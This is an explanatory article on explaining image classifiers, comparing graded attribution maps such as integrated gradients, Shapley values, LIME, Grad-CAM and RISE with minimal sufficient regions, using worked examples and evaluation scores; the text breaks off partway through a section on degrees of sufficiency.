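# Graded attribution maps and minimal sufficient regions as explanations of vision models

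## What are the two kinds of explanation?

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture to one of a fixed list of categories, or classes. Modern classifiers learn to do this from labelled examples, and what they learn is stored as millions of numbers that nobody can interpret as reasons. When a classifier outputs "peacock", even the people who built it usually cannot tell what in the picture led to that output.

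Researchers have mostly tried to fill this gap by identifying relevant parts of the image, in one of two ways. A graded attribution map scores each part of the image by its importance to the output, and people usually view it as a heatmap over the image. A minimal sufficient region is a set of pixels that yields the same output when everything else is hidden, but no longer does if any of those pixels are hidden too. Both use a picture to explain the same prediction, and it is easy to misread one as the other.

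### From pixels to a prediction

A digital photograph is a grid of pixels, each of which holds three numbers for the strength of red, green and blue. Many classifiers work on a version 224 pixels wide and 224 high, a little over 50,000 pixels in all. From these the model computes a class score for every class on its list. ImageNet, the photograph collection behind many of the experiments in this field, has 1,000 classes in its standard version, so a model for it outputs 1,000 scores. A score can be any number. To turn the scores into probabilities, the last step of the model applies a formula known as softmax:

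$$P_c = \frac{e^{S_c}}{\sum_k e^{S_k}}$$

Here $S_c$ is the score of class $c$, and the sum is over all classes. The probability $P_c$ is the model's confidence in class $c$, and the model predicts the class with the highest confidence.

A model's confidence in one class depends on the scores of all the others. Suppose a model with three classes gives a photograph a score of 3 for "husky", 2 for "wolf" and 0 for "sled", so its confidence in "husky" is about 71%. If hiding some of the background lowers the "wolf" score to 1, confidence in "husky" rises to 84%, although the "husky" score is still 3. For this reason, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) used raw scores to generate pictures typical of a class in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*. Explanations of the score and of the confidence can differ for the same photograph.

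Most classifiers in this literature are convolutional networks or vision transformers. A convolutional network passes small filters over the image in successive layers and ends with a stack of coarse grids, called feature maps, each of which records where a visual pattern occurs. A vision transformer cuts the image into square patches, typically 196, and uses an operation called attention to share information among all the patches. Vision-language models combine an image network with one that handles text. Some produce a written reply, while others, such as CLIP, produce a score for how well a caption fits an image.

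A common way to find out what matters in an image is to hide part of it. A mask is an array that marks each pixel or patch as kept or hidden. A soft mask also allows values between 0 and 1, so a pixel can be partly hidden. A fill replaces the hidden pixels, and it may be a plain colour, random noise or a blurred copy of the photograph.

### One photograph explained both ways

In *I Am Big, You Are Little; I Am Right, You Are Wrong* (2025), a tool called ReX produces both explanations for one photograph of a peacock. ReX starts by dividing the image into four parts and eventually gives every pixel a value, its approximate degree of causal responsibility for the output "peacock". A heatmap of these values has a peak over one small part of the picture. ReX then adds pixels in order, highest value first, until the model outputs "peacock" again. In the resulting cut-out, the chosen pixels keep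 their original colours and all the others have a plain fill.

The heatmap shows how much each part of the image mattered to the output, and the cut-out shows which part was enough to preserve it. The two can disagree, as Trędowicz, Struski and colleagues (2026) explain in *What Pixels Are Enough?*. A pixel gets a high value if a small change to it shifts the output a good deal, but the output may survive without that pixel because the same information is present elsewhere in the image. Conversely, a pixel with a low value may be necessary for preserving the output. Vision transformers add a complication because every patch draws on every other, so the model's evidence for one region depends on the whole image. *Keeping Parts Honest* (2026) therefore tests existing classifiers on each explained region in isolation, to measure how much of their accuracy came from outside it.

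A sufficient region, which alone gives a confident classification, is also different from a necessary region, whose removal prevents one. *Real Time Image Saliency for Black Box Classifiers* (Dabkowski and Gal, 2017) shows both for a photograph of seals. The smallest sufficient region contains parts of one seal's face, including the whiskers. The classifier is over 90% confident on this region, though a person would struggle to recognise it. The smallest necessary region is much larger, because it has to include all the evidence for seals.

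An explanation's appearance does not reliably show which of the two kinds it is. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, took a photograph for which a network's top three classes were electric guitar (0.32), acoustic guitar (0.24) and Labrador (0.21). For each class, they displayed a few superpixels, which are patches of similar neighbouring pixels, and greyed out the rest. The displayed patches look like sufficient regions, but their method, LIME, selects them by fitting a weighted sum to the model's outputs on many partly greyed-out copies of the photograph. It does not require the selected patches to reproduce the output on their own. Conversely, Khadka, Kacker and colleagues (2026), in *DD-CAM*, search for a minimal sufficient set of a network's internal units and then display it as a heatmap.

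Heatmaps also differ in the questions they are meant to answer. *Rethinking Saliency Maps* (Elisha, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) says that the field has no consensus on what its maps are for, and points out that "why husky?" and "why husky and not shih-tzu?" require different maps of the same dog.

### Where the object is and where people look

Researchers use "saliency" to refer to graded maps, some sufficient regions, the outlines of prominent objects, and the places where people look in an image. The last two are not explanations of a model.

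Object segmentation marks which pixels belong to an object, but a classifier can name the object from a fraction of those pixels, or from pixels outside it. When *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization* (Zhou, Khosla and colleagues, 2015) mapped the evidence for "briard", a breed of dog, and for "hen", the maps marked the animals' heads. The maps also depended on the class being explained. On one photograph of a domed building, the map for "dome" highlighted the round upper part and the map for "palace" highlighted the flat lower part. Simonyan and colleagues wanted to outline whole objects, and had to add a colour-based segmentation step because their maps might capture only the most distinctive part.

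Researchers often grade heatmaps by how well they overlap the object, which can be misleading. *From Heatmaps to Structured Explanations of Image Classifiers* (2021), from Oregon State University, describes a heatmap method that scored high on such a test but proved unreliable. Gradient-based heatmaps of that period tended to follow strong edges whether or not the classification depended on them. Objects usually have strong edges, so the heatmaps overlapped them.

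Human visual saliency concerns where people look. In *What Catches the Eye?*, He, Borji and colleagues (2018) use "saliency model" to mean a network that predicts where viewers will fix their gaze. An eye tracker records the actual fixations, and a heatmap of them looks much like a heatmap of attribution values. *Bridging Human and Model Attention* (2026) uses separate symbols for the two and measures how far they agree.

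Agreement between models' attention and human gaze varies a lot. In *Gaze-VLM* (2025), 42% of a model's ten most-attended patches fell where people had looked, and training on gaze data raised the figure to 68%. In *Attention Alignment Between Humans and Vision-Language Models* (2026), one vision-language model, Molmo, matched human fixations about as well as the best model the researchers had trained for the comparison, while the other, Qwen, did much worse. Neither result shows whether a map describes its model correctly, because a correct map should disagree with human gaze if the model relies on something people ignore.

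### How the two approaches developed

Graded maps for deep networks date from 2013. Simonyan and colleagues computed how fast the class score changes as each pixel changes, which takes a single backward pass through the network. *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013) described a more direct test, in which portions of the image are covered and the change in the output is recorded. Zhou and colleagues followed with class activation maps, which add up a network's last feature maps, each weighted by its importance for the class. Their method needed a network with a particular kind of final layer. A later variant, Grad-CAM, takes its weights from gradients instead. The textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) still teaches gradient maps and Grad-CAM one after the other.

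Newer models, such as vision-language models, have needed new methods for making heatmaps. *ViRA* (2026) builds one using the attention from the words of the final reply to each piece of the image. It then divides by the attention under a neutral request for a general description, which removes pieces that receive attention whatever the request. The method works for the five open models in the comparison but not for the proprietary ones, because outsiders cannot access their attention values.

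Explanations that isolate regions grew out of work on masks. Fong and Vedaldi (2017), in *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation*, used a "deletion game", which searches for the smallest region whose removal makes a class score collapse, and a "preservation game", which searches for the smallest region that must be kept to hold the score up. Each search took hundreds of steps per image. Dabkowski and Gal trained a second network to produce a mask in one step, at more than a hundred images a second. Carter, Mueller and colleagues (2018), in *What made you do this?*, then defined sufficiency strictly. Their sufficient input subsets are small sets of features that keep a model's output above a chosen threshold when all other features are masked. Their algorithm keeps searching for subsets until the remaining features no longer support the decision, so one image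 can yield several separate subsets.

It was still an open question whether a small region of an image could be enough for a model to classify it confidently. The Oregon State team tested this on 5,000 ImageNet photographs, each divided into a 7 by 7 grid. For about 80% of them, a region covering no more than a fifth of the image preserved at least 90% of the model's original confidence. This is good evidence that small regions can be sufficient on their own, at a coarse resolution, for ordinary photographs and the convolutional networks of the time.

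*Causal Explanations for Image Classifiers* (2024) uses one causal theory to define both minimal sufficient sets of pixels and a graded responsibility value. *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations* (2026) applies such sets to medical images. Trędowicz and colleagues optimise a soft mask to preserve an output the user chooses, such as a class probability or the model's internal summary of the image. They find that different architectures often rely on different regions of the same photograph.

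### The trade-off and what depends on it

A graded map covers the whole image and shows how much each part counted relative to the others. The map can be cluttered, as Khadka and colleagues object, and it rarely comes with a statement of what the model would output if part of the image were hidden. A minimal sufficient region comes with the claim that the output will hold if the rest of the image is hidden in a stated way, and anyone who can run the model can check this. But it makes every pixel in the region look equally important, and it doesn't show a second region that would have served just as well.

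How much this matters depends on the reader's aim. One aim is to predict the model's behavior. Fong and Vedaldi define an explanation as a rule that predicts how a model responds to certain inputs, so its accuracy can be measured. By that standard, a cut-out starts with an advantage because it is already a prediction, though a narrow one, about how the model responds to one altered image.

Another aim is to find misplaced reliance, where a model gets the right answer from the wrong evidence. Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad classifier on 20 photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. It then output "wolf" for almost anything with snow in it. Fong and Vedaldi found an unplanned case, a network for which the spoon counted for more than the jar of sauce in a picture labelled "chocolate sauce". The Oregon State team examined a network trained on more than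 10,000 chest X-rays to detect COVID-19. A detailed heatmap sometimes highlighted printed characters in the corner of the image, whereas a coarser Grad-CAM map had highlighted only the chest. To test whether the network relied on the characters, the team gave it an image with the character intact and the chest blurred. The network still output COVID-19, which confirmed the suspicion raised by the heatmap.

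The last aim is to decide whether to act on one output, as a doctor might with a single scan. Ribeiro and colleagues distinguish this from trusting a model as a whole, which concerns how it will behave once in use. An explanation can influence either decision without giving people better grounds for it. In many of the Oregon State team's own user studies, simple heatmaps increased people's trust in a network but did not improve, or even worsened, their ability to predict its output.

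## What does a value in a graded map mean?

Depending on the method, a value in a graded map may be a slope, a share of the model's confidence, a regression coefficient or an average. Two heatmaps of one photograph can therefore show the same patch in the same red even though the red stands for different quantities. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) traces many of the disagreements between methods to choices of this kind, which users rarely see.

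An invented classifier, small enough to work out by hand, makes the differences visible. It divides a photograph into three patches, which show a peacock's head, its tail and some sky. Its confidence in "peacock" is 0.8 if either the head or the tail is visible, 0.9 if both are, and 0 if neither is. The sky has no effect. As a formula:

$$f(h,t) = 0.8h + 0.8t - 0.7ht$$

Here $h$ and $t$ are the brightness of the head and tail patches relative to the original photograph, from 0 (black) to 1 (unchanged).

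### The gradient

The earliest maps for deep networks give each pixel the gradient of the output:

$$\phi_i = \frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial x_i}$$

The output $f$ is usually the class score or the confidence, and $x_i$ is the brightness of pixel $i$. The value is the change in output per unit of brightness, for a very small change to that pixel alone. It is positive if brightening the pixel raises the output and negative if brightening lowers it, though some maps show only the magnitude. The calculation needs no baseline, and in general the values do not sum to the output or to any change in it.

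The gradient for the peacock's head is $0.8 - 0.7t = 0.1$ when the whole photograph is visible, although the head alone would give a confidence of 0.8. The gradient is small because the tail already supplies nearly all the confidence.

A gradient can even be zero for the only input a model has. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, show this with a network that has a single input:

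$$f(x) = 1 - \max(0,\ 1 - x)$$

The output rises from 0 at $x = 0$ to 1 at $x = 1$ and then stays at 1. At $x = 2$ the gradient is 0, even though moving $x$ from 0 to 2 raised the output from 0 to 1. This flattening is called saturation, and in real networks it can make gradient maps highlight irrelevant parts of a photograph.

A common variant multiplies each gradient by the pixel's brightness, which turns the rate into an amount of output. This doesn't fix saturation, because where the gradient is zero, the product is also zero.

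### Integrated gradients and the baseline

Sundararajan and colleagues' remedy, integrated gradients, adds up the gradients along a straight path from a baseline to the actual image. The baseline is a reference input that stands for the absence of evidence, often a black image, in which case the photograph gradually fades in from black. The value of pixel $i$ is

$$\mathrm{IG}_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

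where $x'$ is the baseline and $\alpha$ is the fraction of the path covered so far. In practice, a sum over 20 to 300 evenly spaced images replaces the integral.

In the saturation example with a baseline of 0, the path to $x = 2$ runs through the points $2\alpha$. The gradient is 1 over the first half of the path, where $2\alpha$ is below 1, and 0 over the second half, so the integral is 1/2. Multiplying by $2 - 0$ gives 1, which is the whole change in the output.

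This is an instance of a general property called completeness:

$$\sum_i \mathrm{IG}_i = f(x) - f(x')$$

The values add up to the output for the image minus the output for the baseline. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) points out that this property, called completeness, gives the size and sign of a value their meaning. Each value is an amount of output, and a negative value counts against the class. The peacock's head and tail get 0.45 each, for the full confidence of 0.9, and the sky gets 0.

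Signed values can show what a plain highlight would hide. Sundararajan and colleagues explained a network that grades eye disease from photographs of the retina. Pixels around the edges of lesions had positive values and pixels inside the lesions had negative ones, so the researchers inferred that the network focuses on the boundaries.

All these amounts are relative to the baseline. Sarpong and Commey take a model that multiplies two inputs, $f = x_1x_2$, with both inputs equal to 1. From a baseline of (0, 0), integrated gradients assigns 1/2 to each input. From a baseline of (1, 0), it assigns 0 to the first and 1 to the second. Neither result is wrong, because they explain different changes that lead to the same output of the same model.

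If the baseline for a photograph is black, the factor $(x_i - x'_i)$ is zero for any black pixel, so that pixel gets a value of zero however much the model relies on it. A grey baseline causes the same problem for grey pixels. Other options are a blurred copy of the photograph, random noise, or an average over many baselines drawn from the training images. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline that contains no signal and has an output near zero. An output near zero is not enough by itself, because someone could alter a photograph of a microscope very slightly so that its score for "elephant" is zero. A map that used this photograph as its baseline would reflect the altered microscope as well as the image being explained.

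### Shapley values

The Shapley value comes from game theory, where it divides a joint payoff among the players. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, made it a general way to explain models. For an image, the players are usually patches. Start with every patch hidden, reveal them one at a time in some order, and note how much the output changes when patch $i$ appears. The Shapley value of the patch is the average of that change over all possible orders:

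$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{d!}\sum_{\pi}\Big[v\big(\mathrm{Pre}_i^{\pi}\cup\{i\}\big) - v\big(\mathrm{Pre}_i^{\pi}\big)\Big]$$

Here $d$ is the number of patches, $\pi$ is one ordering of them, $\mathrm{Pre}_i^{\pi}$ is the set of patches that come before $i$ in that order, and $v$ is the output when only the given patches are visible. The peacock's head adds 0.8 to the output in the half of all orders where it comes before the tail and 0.1 in the half where it comes after, so its average contribution is 0.45.

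Shapley values are signed amounts of the model's output, and they also sum to the difference between the output for the full image and the output with everything hidden. Computing them requires a rule for what a hidden patch contains. One rule fills it with fixed content, and another averages the output over contents that are plausible given the visible patches. The two rules can give different values whenever neighbouring patches resemble each other, as they do in most photographs.

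Shapley values and integrated gradients agree for the peacock, but they can differ. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of a model that outputs the smaller of two inputs, here 1 and 3, with a baseline of zero for both. Integrated gradients assigns the whole output of 1 to the first input, because that input is always the smaller one along the straight path from the baseline. Shapley values split the output equally, because neither input can raise it while the other stays at zero. They call the preference for one result over the other "somewhat subjective".

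An exact calculation needs the model's output for every possible set of visible patches, and a typical vision transformer with 196 patches has about $10^{59}$ such sets. Practical methods therefore approximate. *ShapBPT* (Rashid, Amparore and colleagues, 2026) merges neighbouring pixels of similar colour into larger and larger regions, forming a tree with the whole image at its root. It then works down the tree, repeatedly splitting the region with the highest total value until it has used a budget of 100 to 1,000 model runs. Finally, it divides each unsplit region's value equally among its pixels. A pixel in a large region can therefore have a lower value than one in a small region, even if the large region contributes more.

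### LIME

LIME fits a weighted sum to the classifier's outputs on copies of the photograph in which a random selection of superpixels is grey. By default it uses 50 superpixels and 1,000 copies, according to *Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models* (2019). With a constant term $w_0$ added to the version in *GLIME* (2023), the fit is

$$\min_{w_0,\,w}\ \mathbb{E}_z\Big[\pi(z)\big(f(z) - w_0 - w^{\top}z\big)^2\Big] + \lambda\lVert w\rVert^2$$

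Here $z$ is a list with a one for each visible superpixel and a zero for each grey one, $f(z)$ is the classifier's output for the copy described by $z$, and $\pi(z)$ gives more weight to copies that resemble the original. The last term penalizes large coefficients. Each coefficient in $w$ becomes the value of every pixel in one superpixel.

A coefficient is the average signed change in output from showing its superpixel, according to the fitted sum. Its value depends on how strongly the weights favour copies close to the original. If each hidden patch cuts a copy's weight to a quarter and there is no penalty, copies with the tail visible carry 80% of the total weight. Showing the head adds 0.1 to the output when the tail is visible and 0.8 when it is hidden, so the head's coefficient is $0.8 \times 0.1 + 0.2 \times 0.8 = 0.24$. With equal weights for all copies it would be 0.45, and with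 weights concentrated on the least altered copies it would approach 0.1, the same as the gradient.

LIME does not guarantee completeness. In this example, the values for the head and tail sum to 0.48, while the confidence they produce together is 0.9. Lundberg and Lee found that one choice of weights, with no penalty, makes the coefficients equal to the Shapley values, but LIME's usual weights do not.

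### Grad-CAM

Grad-CAM works on the feature maps inside a convolutional network. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, begin with the gradient of the class score with respect to every cell of every feature map in the last such layer. They average these gradients over each feature map $A^k$ to get one weight per map:

$$\alpha_k = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}$$

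$S_c$ is the score of class $c$ before softmax, and $Z$ is the number of cells. The weighted maps are then added together, cell by cell, and negative results become zero:

$$L_{ij} = \max\Big(0,\ \sum_k \alpha_k A^k_{ij}\Big)$$

Suppose a network has two feature maps with weights 0.5 and −1. A cell where the maps have values 4 and 1 gets $2 - 1 = 1$. A cell where they have values 1 and 3 gets $0.5 - 3 = -2.5$, which Grad-CAM sets to 0. Smooth interpolation then enlarges the resulting grid, perhaps 14 by 14 cells, to the size of the photograph.

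Selvaraju and colleagues drop negative values because those cells probably belong to other classes, and because the maps otherwise sometimes highlight more than the chosen class. A zero in a Grad-CAM map can therefore mean either that the cell made no difference or that it counted against the class. Grad-CAM needs no baseline image. If the negative values were kept, the map would sum to the class score, apart from any constant term, in networks with the architecture that the older class activation maps (CAM) require. In other networks the values have no fixed sum.

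In *Keep CALM and Improve Visual Feature Attribution*, Kim, Choe and colleagues (2021) tried to state in words what a CAM value is. Their best attempt was roughly "the feature value at this location before pooling and softmax, relative to the highest in the image", which they thought would baffle even experts. They also noticed that adding the same constant to every class's feature values changes the map but leaves all the probabilities the same. Their alternative, CALM, trains the classifier to treat the location of the evidence as an unknown. Each value in the map for a class is then the probability that the evidence was at that location and that the image belongs to that class, and the values sum to the model's confidence in the class. CALM requires training a new classifier, which is somewhat less accurate.

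### RISE

Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, use random masks and need no access to the inside of the model. They draw a 7 by 7 grid in which each cell is visible with probability 1/2, enlarge it smoothly to the size of the photograph and shift it by a random amount. They repeat this 4,000 to 8,000 times, run the classifier on each masked photograph and average the masks, weighted by the output each one produced:

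$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{Np}\sum_{n=1}^{N} f(x\odot M_n)\,M_n(i)$$

Here $M_n$ is the $n$-th mask, $p$ is the probability that a pixel is visible, and $\odot$ multiplies the photograph by the mask pixel by pixel, so hidden pixels turn black. A pixel's value in the map is an estimate of the model's average confidence when that pixel is visible.

The average confidence when a part of the image is visible does not measure how much that part contributes. When the peacock's head is visible, the tail is visible half the time, so the head's value is $(0.9 + 0.8)/2 = 0.85$. When the sky is visible, the head and tail are each visible half the time, so the sky's value is $(0 + 0.8 + 0.8 + 0.9)/4 = 0.625$, even though the sky has no effect on the model. In a RISE map, the neutral level is the average confidence over all masks, so a part that counts against the class has a value below that average rather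 than below zero.

The table compares the six methods. The peacock's tail always gets the same value as the head, and Grad-CAM has no entry because the invented classifier has no feature maps.

| Method | Unit | Negative values | Values sum to | Reference needed | Head | Sky |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | output per unit of brightness | yes, unless absolute | nothing fixed | none | 0.10 | 0 |
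| Integrated gradients | output | yes | change in output from the baseline | baseline image | 0.45 | 0 |
| Shapley | output | yes | change in output from all hidden | rule for hidden patches | 0.45 | 0 |
| LIME | output | yes | nothing exact | fill and weights | 0.24 | 0 |
| Grad-CAM | class score | no | nothing fixed | none | – | – |
| RISE | average output | no, for a probability | nothing fixed | fill and share visible | 0.85 | 0.625 |

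If software scales each map to its own maximum, the head is the same colour in all five maps, though its value ranges from 0.10 to 0.85. Sarpong and Commey conclude that disagreement between two methods is informative about the model only to the extent that they share their baseline and other choices.

### Pointwise and contrastive maps

A value also depends on which output the map explains. Elisha and colleagues classify maps by reference frame and granularity. The reference frame is either pointwise ("why husky?") or contrastive ("why husky and not shih-tzu?"). The granularity is either a single class or a group of classes ("why dog?"). The two can be combined, as in "why husky and not other dogs?". Most well-known methods, including Grad-CAM and integrated gradients, normally produce pointwise maps for a single class.

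Comparing pointwise maps for different classes can be useful. Petsiuk and colleagues examined a photograph of several sheep in which a network also detected a cow. The map for "cow" was brightest on the one black sheep, possibly because the training data contained few black sheep.

When two classes share most of their evidence, a pointwise map can fail to show what separates them. Suppose a husky's fur adds 2.0 to the "husky" score and 1.9 to the "wolf" score, while its blue eyes add 0.5 to "husky" and take 0.3 from "wolf". The fur dominates the pointwise map for "husky". Subtracting the "wolf" map gives 0.1 for the fur and 0.8 for the eyes.

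Subtracting one class's map from another's is valid for integrated gradients and Shapley values because both methods are linear, which means that the map for the difference between two outputs equals the difference between their maps. The values in the resulting map sum to the change in the gap between the two classes' outputs. If those outputs are raw scores, the softmax formula gives $S_A - S_B = \ln(P_A/P_B)$, so the map explains the ratio of the two confidences, which doesn't depend on the scores of other classes.

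Kim and colleagues form contrastive maps by subtracting one class's probabilities from another's at each location. They checked the results on pairs of bird species that differ only in known body parts. For a pair that differed in the head and wings, the CALM difference map marked those parts and the CAM difference map did not. They also make group maps by adding the probabilities of several classes, such as all the dog breeds in ImageNet.

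### Insertion and deletion scores

Researchers cannot compare a map with a correct answer, because nobody knows the correct answer for a real network. Most papers use two scores that Petsiuk and colleagues introduced. For the deletion score, a program removes pixels from the photograph in order, highest value first, and records the model's confidence as it goes. For the insertion score, the program starts from an image without the evidence and adds the pixels in the same order. In both cases the score is the average confidence along the way:

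$$\text{deletion} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N} f\big(x_{\text{without top }k}\big) \qquad \text{insertion} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N} f\big(x_{\text{only top }k}\big)$$

A good map has a low deletion score, because confidence collapses early, and a high insertion score, because confidence recovers early.

For the peacock, removing the head, then the tail, then the sky leaves confidences of 0.8, 0 and 0, which average to a deletion score of 0.27. Adding them in the same order gives 0.8, 0.9 and 0.9, for an insertion score of 0.87. A map that ranked the sky first would score 0.57 on both.

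Schinagl, Fruhwirth-Reisinger and colleagues (2026) stress in *Learn to Rank* that both scores depend only on the ranking of a map's values, not on their size. All five peacock maps in the table rank the sky last, so they get identical scores. A good score is therefore evidence that a map ranks the important parts first, but not that one patch matters twice as much as another.

The fill also affects the scores. For deletion, Petsiuk and colleagues turn pixels black rather than blurring them, because a classifier can often recover a small blurred patch from its surroundings. For insertion, they start from a blurred copy of the photograph, because on a plain background the outline of the inserted pixels could become evidence. An oval region, for example, might look like a balloon. With these settings, RISE scored 0.108 for deletion and 0.727 for insertion in 2018, on ImageNet with the convolutional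 network ResNet50. LIME scored 0.122 and 0.694, and Grad-CAM scored 0.123 and 0.677.

*Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) reports that sharp maps do better on deletion and spread-out maps do better on insertion. Insertion starts far from the real photograph, so a spread-out map scores higher by adding secondary evidence early. In the paper's comparison, RISE, whose maps are more spread out, did best on insertion, and the paper's own sharper method did best on deletion.

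Both scores track the model's confidence in a single class, so neither can show whether a map marks the pixels that distinguish a husky from a shih-tzu. A contrastive map is meant to explain why the model chose class B over class A. To score one, Elisha and colleagues remove between 10% and 90% of the highest-valued pixels and average $f_A - f_B$ during the removal. The score is high if removing these pixels shifts the model's preference from B towards A.

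### Learning the ranking directly

Because the scores have become the standard, some recent methods optimise them. MDA searches for the best order of patches separately for each image, which takes many seconds. AHA, by Schinagl and colleagues, instead trains a second network, the explainer, to produce maps that score well.

Ordinary training cannot optimise a ranking, because most small changes in the values leave the order unchanged and the rest change it abruptly. AHA replaces the sorting step with a soft version, in which each region belongs partly to several places in the order. This makes the masks soft too, so the scores change smoothly with the values. During training, the explainer proposes a map, the program averages it over a grid of 7 to 28 cells per side, and the classifier runs on 16 stages of removal and insertion. The explainer learns to minimise the deletion score minus the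 insertion score. Training takes about four and a half hours on four graphics cards for each classifier. Afterwards, the explainer needs a single pass per image, and a user can refine the map with a few more training steps on that image.

The comparison below uses a vision transformer, ViT-B/16, and 50,000 ImageNet photographs. The scores are averages over black, grey and blurred fills. TIS removes subsets of patches, and LeGrad uses gradients with respect to the transformer's attention.

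| Method | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.286 | 0.498 | 0.014 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.186 | 0.554 | 0.251 |
| LeGrad | 0.167 | 0.567 | 0.006 |
| MDA | 0.156 | 0.611 | 13.6 |
| TIS | 0.142 | 0.638 | 1.17 |
| AHA | 0.138 | 0.611 | 0.016 |
| AHA, three refinement steps | 0.121 | 0.649 | 0.547 |

The lead depends on the model. On ConvNeXt, a recent convolutional network, AHA had a better (lower) deletion score than Grad-CAM, 0.174 against 0.275, but a worse insertion score, 0.591 against 0.627. This fits the pattern of sharp and spread-out maps. Scores also depend on the choice of photographs and fills, so scores from different papers are not comparable. On 5,000 photographs that the classifier recognised with high confidence, and with MDA's preferred fills, MDA's insertion score on the same ViT-B/16 rose from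 0.611 to 0.856.

A method trained on two scores can be expected to do well on them, so Schinagl and colleagues added other tests. ROAD replaces removed regions with a noisy blend of their surroundings, so that the shape of the removed area reveals less. AHA came first on this test. MAS takes into account the size of the values as well as their order, and MDA stayed slightly ahead of AHA on it. In AHA, the size of a value affects how cleanly the soft sort separates the regions, but it does not correspond to any amount of confidence.

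Without refinement, AHA doesn't use the classifier when it makes a map. The map is a prediction, learned in training, of what will matter to that classifier. Schinagl and colleagues demonstrated this by retraining a copy of the classifier on photographs in which every pair of sunglasses came with a small white circle, which the copy learned to rely on. AHA, which had learned from the original classifier, at first highlighted the usual features of sunglasses and missed the circle. The highlight moved to the circle over up to five refinement steps that used the retrained copy.

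## What makes an image region sufficient?

A region is sufficient if the model's output stays the same when a fill replaces everything outside it. For an image $x$, a region $S$ and a fill $r$, let $(x_S; r)$ be the picture with the original pixels inside $S$ and the fill everywhere else. The usual definition is

$$\arg\max_k f_k(x_S; r) = \arg\max_k f_k(x)$$

where $f_k$ is the model's confidence in class $k$. In words, both pictures have the same top class. Whether a region passes depends on the output to preserve, the units that make up the region, and the fill. A different choice of any of these can turn a sufficient region into an insufficient one, although the model is the same.

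### The output and the unit

The peacock classifier gives a confidence of 0.8 for the head or the tail alone, and 0.9 for both together. If a region only has to preserve the top class, the head and the tail are each sufficient. *One Explanation is Not Enough* (Shitole, Li and colleagues, 2020) instead requires a region to keep at least 90% of the original confidence, which here is 0.81. Neither part reaches that alone, so the only minimal sufficient region contains both.

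The gap can be much wider in a real network. *Sufficient, Necessary and Complete Causal Explanations in Image Classification* (Kelly and Chockler, 2025) shows a photograph that a ResNet50 labels "washbasin" with a confidence of 0.6. A tiny region preserves the label, but with a confidence of only 0.04, which can still be the highest of the 1,000 classes. Kelly and Chockler therefore let the user set a number $\delta$ and require the region to keep at least $\delta$ times the original confidence. Trędowicz and colleagues offer the option of preserving the model's internal summary of the image. This is stricter than preserving one class, because the summary also carries information about the other classes.

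The unit may be a pixel, a patch or something inside the network. On the 7 by 7 grid that Shitole and colleagues use, the smallest possible region is a forty-ninth of the image. Khadka and colleagues use feature maps in convolutional networks. In vision transformers, they use patch tokens, which are lists of numbers that represent the patches, just before the last processing block. By then the tokens have exchanged information in all the earlier blocks, and the method always keeps the extra token from which the network computes its answer. A sufficient set of these patch tokens is therefore not a sufficient set of patches in the photograph.

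Soria, Chihani and colleagues (2025), in *Formal Abductive Latent Explanations for Prototype-Based Networks*, argue that pixels are the wrong unit for explaining a model to people. They study networks that compare parts of an image with prototypes, which are typical parts of training images. Such a network normally explains the label "royal penguin" by showing the best-matching prototypes, such as a royal penguin's beak. In their example, a second image matches the beak equally well but also has strong emperor penguin features, and the network labels it "emperor penguin", so the beak is not sufficient for "royal penguin". They instead list enough similarities between parts of an image and prototypes to guarantee that the network gives the same label to every image that shares them.

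### Minimal and smallest

The whole image is always sufficient, so a useful definition must also exclude unnecessary parts. A sufficient region is minimal if removing any part of it makes it insufficient, and it is the smallest if no other sufficient region has fewer units. Suppose the peacock's head fills one patch and is sufficient alone, while its tail fills five patches and is sufficient only when all five are visible. The tail is then a minimal sufficient region, although it is five times the size of the smallest one, the head.

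Researchers also test minimality in two ways. *Causal Explanations for Image Classifiers* requires that no smaller region inside the chosen one is sufficient. Khadka and colleagues require only that removing any single unit makes the region insufficient, a property they call 1-minimality. The two tests can disagree when units interact. Suppose the model needs the first of three patches, and each of the other two misleads it unless both are visible. Removing either of those two changes the output, but removing both restores it, so the set of three is 1-minimal even though the first patch is sufficient alone.

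Under this definition, the minimal sufficient region is empty if the model already outputs "peacock" for an image made entirely of fill.

### Three strengths of claim

The weakest claim of sufficiency is that the model's output stays the same when the rest of the image is replaced with a single fill, such as black. This can be checked by running the model once, but the output might still change with a grey fill.

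A stronger claim covers a distribution of fills. A region is $\delta$-sufficient if

$$\Pr_{z}\big[\arg\max_k f_k(x_S; z) = c\big] \ge \delta$$

where $c$ is the original class and $z$ is a random setting of the hidden pixels. Here $\delta$ is a share of fills rather than a share of confidence. Anchors, a later method by the researchers who developed LIME, looks for conditions of this kind by sampling. If 1,000 random fills all preserve the class, one can be 95% confident that at least 99.7% of fills do, but exceptions may remain. The result also depends on the distribution, since random noise and patches from other photographs are very different tests.

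*Sufficient and Necessary Explanations (and What Lies in Between)* (2024) instead defines a region as sufficient if the model's average output over the fills is within a tolerance of the original output. This definition is weaker in one respect, because large errors in opposite directions can cancel. For example, if the model's confidence is 1 for half the fills and 0 for the other half, the average is 0.5, which exactly matches an original confidence of 0.5.

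The strongest claim covers every allowed setting of the hidden pixels:

$$\arg\max_k f_k(x_S; z) = c \quad \text{for every allowed } z$$

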